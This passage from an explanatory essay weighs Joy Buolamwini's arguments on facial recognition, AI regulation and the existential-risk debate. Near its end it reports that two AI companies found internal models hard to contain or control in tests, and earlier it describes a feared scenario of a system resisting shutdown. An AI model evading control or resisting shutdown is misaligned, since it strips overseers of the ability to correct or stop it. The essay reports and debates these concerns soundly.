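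In a 2025 lecture at Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Buolamwini said better accuracy "doesn’t mean better outcomes" and just makes it easier to target vulnerable communities. That goes too far, since a more accurate search might well have spared Williams his thirty hours in jail. Her argument about surveillance is stronger when she keeps it separate from the arrests. Tests, corroboration and redress are the right response to false matches, but mass tracking needs a limit on use that applies however well the software performs, which no test before deployment can supply. A moratorium would be such a limit, but when she called for one in her TIME interview, she gave false arrests as the reason. She wanted Congress to pass the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023, which would have barred federal agencies from using the technology unless Congress specifically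 allowed it, but the bill did not pass.

In the same lecture, she returned to cars, saying that manufacturers recall defective models, but AI companies announce that they have fixed the bias while flawed versions remain in use. Unlike Dignum's, her comparison includes a duty to withdraw products already released.

### The rules she praised

The American document closest to her list is the nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. It calls for safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and a human alternative. On Democracy Now!, Buolamwini urged President Biden to make federal agencies follow it and then to seek a law.

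Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 included several of the same principles. Buolamwini welcomed it but told Syed that it mostly affected government agencies and areas with federal funding. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. "Executive orders can be reversed," she said at Duke that spring, which was why she wanted laws. Some of the order's substance survived in instructions the White House budget office issued in April 2025, which still require federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, maintain human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. These instructions do not bind a city police force or a company selling to private customers.

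Buolamwini's preferred model was the European Union's AI Act. In June 2023 she told Democracy Now! that it "explicitly bans" live facial recognition in public spaces, and in November she praised the ban to Syed as a red line. Her description matched the version that the European Parliament had approved in June. The final law, adopted in 2024, has a narrower ban, which has applied since February 2025 and covers live identification in public spaces only when it is used for law enforcement. A member state may still let police use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. By 2025 Buolamwini was telling Millman, more accurately, that the Act had "a restriction" on live facial recognition.

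Neither of her two main cases would fall under the ban. Detroit's police searched with stills from recorded video. The Act allows such searches but treats them as high-risk, and it forbids police to make a decision that harms someone based solely on a match. Airport identity checks like the TSA's are not on the high-risk list, because the Act exempts software that only confirms that people are who they say they are.

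The Act comes closer to her demands in its duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers must check their training data, document the system's limits, design it for human oversight and assess it before putting it on the market. The Act as adopted set most of these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU has made less progress on redress. People can complain to a regulator under the Act, but in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal to make it easier to sue for damage caused by AI.

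## Her view of the debate about AI risk

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is an existential risk, or "x-risk", a danger that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Fortune (2023) repeated a common complaint that such appeals direct attention to possible long-term dangers and away from propaganda and bias. Buolamwini made much the same complaint in her book five months later.

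Buolamwini gave her view in interviews and in a book excerpt that MIT Technology Review published just before the book's release. She says that AI can already kill people slowly, and that the x-risk she worries about is the risk of being "excoded", or harmed by an AI system. She does not believe that AI threatens humanity as a superintelligent agent, but she wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. She argues that ranking hypothetical harm above present harm shifts money and lawmakers' attention. She also says that companies could decline to release tools they fear could end humanity. Evidence can settle some of these claims, but she redefines "x-risk", and her view of whom to help first is a moral judgment.

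### How AI can "kill us slowly"

When Tonya Mosley asked on Fresh Air whether she feared that AI would destroy humanity, Buolamwini said she was concerned with how AI systems "can kill us slowly already". She explained this with the idea of structural violence, the harm done when people cannot get health care, housing or an income, as opposed to harm from a gun or a bomb. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who introduced the term in 1969, counted a harm as violence if society could have avoided it, whether or not anyone intended it. By that standard, a death from tuberculosis is violence today but was not in the eighteenth century, before doctors could cure the disease.

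Buolamwini argues that AI does not have to be superintelligent to be fatal. Her examples include software that helps decide who gets insurance or a donated organ. She told Syed that she also worried about systems that refuse tenants a home or steer them to polluted areas. A more sudden danger she cites is a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian it fails to detect.

That wider point is correct, and some of the best evidence for the slower kind of harm comes from health care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care, which used predicted costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the software ranked them below white patients who were no sicker. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

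But Obermeyer's team measured access to care, and "kill" is a claim about deaths. To support it, a researcher would have to show that people died who would have lived if humans, who may also have been biased, had still made the decisions. Buolamwini came closer to a case of this kind on a panel in December 2023, recorded in WIRED's *AI Horizons* (2023). She cited a lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare over patients who lost their insurance cover and left care too early, and said the lawsuit alleged that the insurer's algorithm was wrong on about 90% of claims. The plaintiffs' figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and they estimate that only about one policyholder in 500 appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all decisions could be much lower. The insurer denies using the tool to make coverage decisions.

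*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a paper by seven philosophers and policy researchers, criticises Buolamwini for mixing different kinds of harm. According to the paper, her book moves between weapons, deaths of individuals and structural violence without clearly separating them. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but the paper finds the same vagueness in researchers who fear extinction. The criticism is less fair to the Fresh Air interview, in which she contrasted acute with structural violence. Still, proving that AI causes individual deaths does little to show how likely it is to cause human extinction.

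### What she means by "x-risk"

Eliza Strickland of IEEE Spectrum asked Buolamwini what she thought of superintelligent AI as an existential risk (x-risk). Buolamwini said the x-risk that concerned her was "the x-risk of being excoded". On the WIRED panel, she again used the term for people who could be "exploited, extorted, even exterminated".

Her redefinition may be helpful or confusing, but it is not a factual claim. It makes the political point that people already harmed deserve the urgency others reserve for extinction. It also lets her answer a question about the survival of humanity without giving an opinion on it. In the book excerpt she does give an opinion, writing that she does not regard AI systems by themselves as an existential risk as superintelligent agents. She offers no argument for this prediction about technology. Her research on face analysis cannot support it, because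 the errors of a 2017 gender classifier are almost no evidence of what a much more capable system might do.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face who joined her on the panel, offered a better link between the two meanings. She said people wrongly imagine that the danger will begin suddenly at some future moment, but the world is already on the path to any such moment. She regretted that "predominantly, privileged, white men" had claimed the word "existential", and proposed speaking of a right to existence instead.

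Some researchers on existential risk have made a similar connection. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how present-day systems could affect dangers from other sources, even without human-level intelligence. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". If harms do accumulate this way, Buolamwini's concerns could be part of existential risk in the usual sense. But someone would have to show how unfair decisions about housing or insurance could add up to a collapse that humanity never recovers from. She has not made that argument, and her case for helping the people affected does not depend on it.

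### How outlets presented her answers

In the web version of the Fresh Air interview, WHYY's *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, editors sharpened her answer about slow killing by writing in the heading above it that "catastrophizing" about future AI "neglects the harm it can do now". In the answer itself, she said what concerned her and added autonomous weapons to the list, but she did not use the word "catastrophizing" or accuse anyone of neglect. The heading is closer to the argument in her book, so it gave readers of the website a fair idea of her general position but a poor one of her reply to Mosley.

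The Center for Humane Technology seems to have renamed its podcast episode with her. The episode is titled "No One is Immune to AI Harms", but an older web address for it contains the words "why AI bias is existential". That phrase resembles her own use of "x-risk" but could mislead anyone who knows only the standard meaning. In the Center's much milder summary, she argues that bias "poses risks to marginalized people", which few people would dispute.

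Superintelligence did come up in that conversation. The host, Aza Raskin, said that Altman expected it in four years, and the Center published a correction because Altman had predicted ten. According to the Center's summary on the podcast's website, Buolamwini argued that the most urgent risks were bias, discrimination and the concentration of power in technology companies. Many people who study catastrophic risk also worry about this concentration of power.

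### Autonomous weapons

Buolamwini takes seriously one risk of sudden, large-scale killing, from lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, and she wants governments to ban them. She told Syed about a video of a four-legged robot with a gun on its back, and asked what would happen if armies or police forces gave such machines facial recognition and the machines confused civilians with combatants. She added that the machines would be extremely dangerous even without any racial, gender or age bias. Here she applies her argument about surveillance, that better accuracy does not make every use acceptable.

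At the WIRED event, Buolamwini said that militaries were already using AI to select targets while knowing that bystanders would die. A ban on autonomous weapons might not stop this, because an officer who approves a target recommended by software has formally made the decision, even if the approval takes only seconds. To cover such cases, a treaty would need to define how much human judgment is enough. That definition would be difficult to write, and compliance would be harder still to inspect. Her low opinion of last-minute human approval suggests she would want a strict definition.

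She also recalled that, before she began her own work, a thousand researchers had signed a letter calling for a ban, which the Future of Life Institute organised in 2015. People who fear superintelligence and people who reject the idea have therefore supported the same measure for more than ten years. Many specialists share the concern. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first among 24 options, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them. Concentration of power followed with 23.5%. The experts were too divided to show that the field as a whole puts either present or future harm first.

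### Does talk of extinction divert attention?

In the book excerpt, Buolamwini argues that people who call hypothetical existential harm more important than existing harm shift resources and legislative attention away from existing harm. Researchers have tested part of this causal claim.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect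 the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and did not clearly change in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. In every group in the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

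One result was consistent with Buolamwini's view. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers were testing many hypotheses, which makes some striking results likely by chance. After they corrected for this, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points.

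The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about years of news coverage, since participants answered after reading five items. Participants could also rate every issue as a great concern, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. Buolamwini's claim was about resources and legislation, which the experiments did not measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, makes the same point and says that the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remains an open question.

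Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, as talk of extinction spread, but they attribute both trends to the success of ChatGPT. They also point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They add that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive funding.

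These examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, but not what the same politicians would have done without that talk. In a later example from California, Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the largest models in the autumn of 2025 and one on companion chatbots two weeks later. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for instance, may do little to stop a future system from pursuing goals of its own. Buolamwini may be right that particular grants or hours of parliamentary time went to the wrong problem, but she would need budgets and legislative records to show it, and she cites none in these interviews.

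### Whether present harm should come first

Buolamwini could argue for dealing with present harm first even if talk of extinction diverted nothing from it. In a passage from the book that ran in MIT Technology Review's newsletter and was reposted by AIPressRoom, she writes that existing systems that cause demonstrated harm are "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real". But sentience, the capacity to feel, is the wrong test. The people she is answering mostly fear that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen, or that a very capable system will pursue a badly chosen goal and resist being shut down. Neither scenario requires the system to feel anything.

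Her reason is also open to question, since people often judge a danger by its size as well as its certainty. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of an AI doomsday, argues from the size of the stakes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. Many researchers think the chance is higher. In a survey cited by Hoes and Gilardi, the median machine learning researcher put the probability of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%.

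One can object that these probabilities are opinions, and that multiplying a guess by billions of lives can make almost any other problem look trivial. Buolamwini also has a moral reply that does not depend on the numbers. Someone wrongly denied medical treatment has a claim against the people responsible, and a larger danger elsewhere does not cancel it. This is a good reason to compensate that person now, but not to ignore extinction, just as a hospital's duty to its current patients does not excuse a government from preparing for a pandemic.

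Outside tests before release, honest documentation and a duty to report failures could reveal both biased hiring tools and models that help people make weapons, though the tests would differ. When the book appeared in 2023, the best-known AI systems mainly answered questions. Current ones carry out long tasks with little supervision, so calling loss of control over them "hypothetical" is now a weaker reason to put off work on that risk.

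### The challenge to stop releasing models

Finally, Buolamwini questions the companies' sincerity. If they really believed that their tools could end humanity, she writes, they could show it by not releasing them. Fortune observed that the statement of May 2023 promoted the power of the technology without committing Altman or Amodei to any action that might limit their options.

She appeared with Altman six months after he signed it. *Unmasking the Future of AI with Dr. Joy Buolamwini and Sam Altman*, a viewer's notes on the recording, says she wanted to address current harm, such as misdiagnoses of people of colour and wrongful imprisonment, rather than hypothetical existential risks. According to the notes, both speakers agreed that AI was not inevitable, and Altman called it a tool, not a creature. The notes include no reply from him on extinction and do not mention her challenge to withhold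 models. At the WIRED event a month later, she said nothing he had said surprised her and called his outlook a familiar "privileged optimism". She had wanted him to be more specific.

A company could answer that the statement referred to future systems, not the ones it was selling, or that holding back would leave the market to less careful rivals. The first answer is consistent, but it will stop applying as the systems improve. The second is a reason to seek rules that bind everyone. Altman has said he wants such rules, and Buolamwini would welcome them too. OpenAI has also withheld a model before. In February 2019 it declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse, but it released the model that November.

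By late 2026 some of the companies' own employees were asking the same question. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many staff no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

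The report relies on anonymous sources, and "unsafe" does not necessarily mean capable of causing extinction. But the report makes the fears harder to dismiss as marketing, because a company earns nothing from a model it cannot sell. It also shows that Buolamwini's challenge was practical, since people inside these companies are now seriously discussing withholding models.

Anthropic may have replied out of self-interest, but it identified a weakness in her proposal. If a model is dangerous because its makers cannot reliably control it, the danger exists as soon as they run it, whether or not customers have access. Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Buolamwini could audit Microsoft's and IBM's face software because they sold it, but outsiders can audit a model that never leaves the company only if the company or the law gives them access. A company that took her challenge seriously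 would therefore have to either consider not building such a model or let independent testers examine it before using it, even internally.
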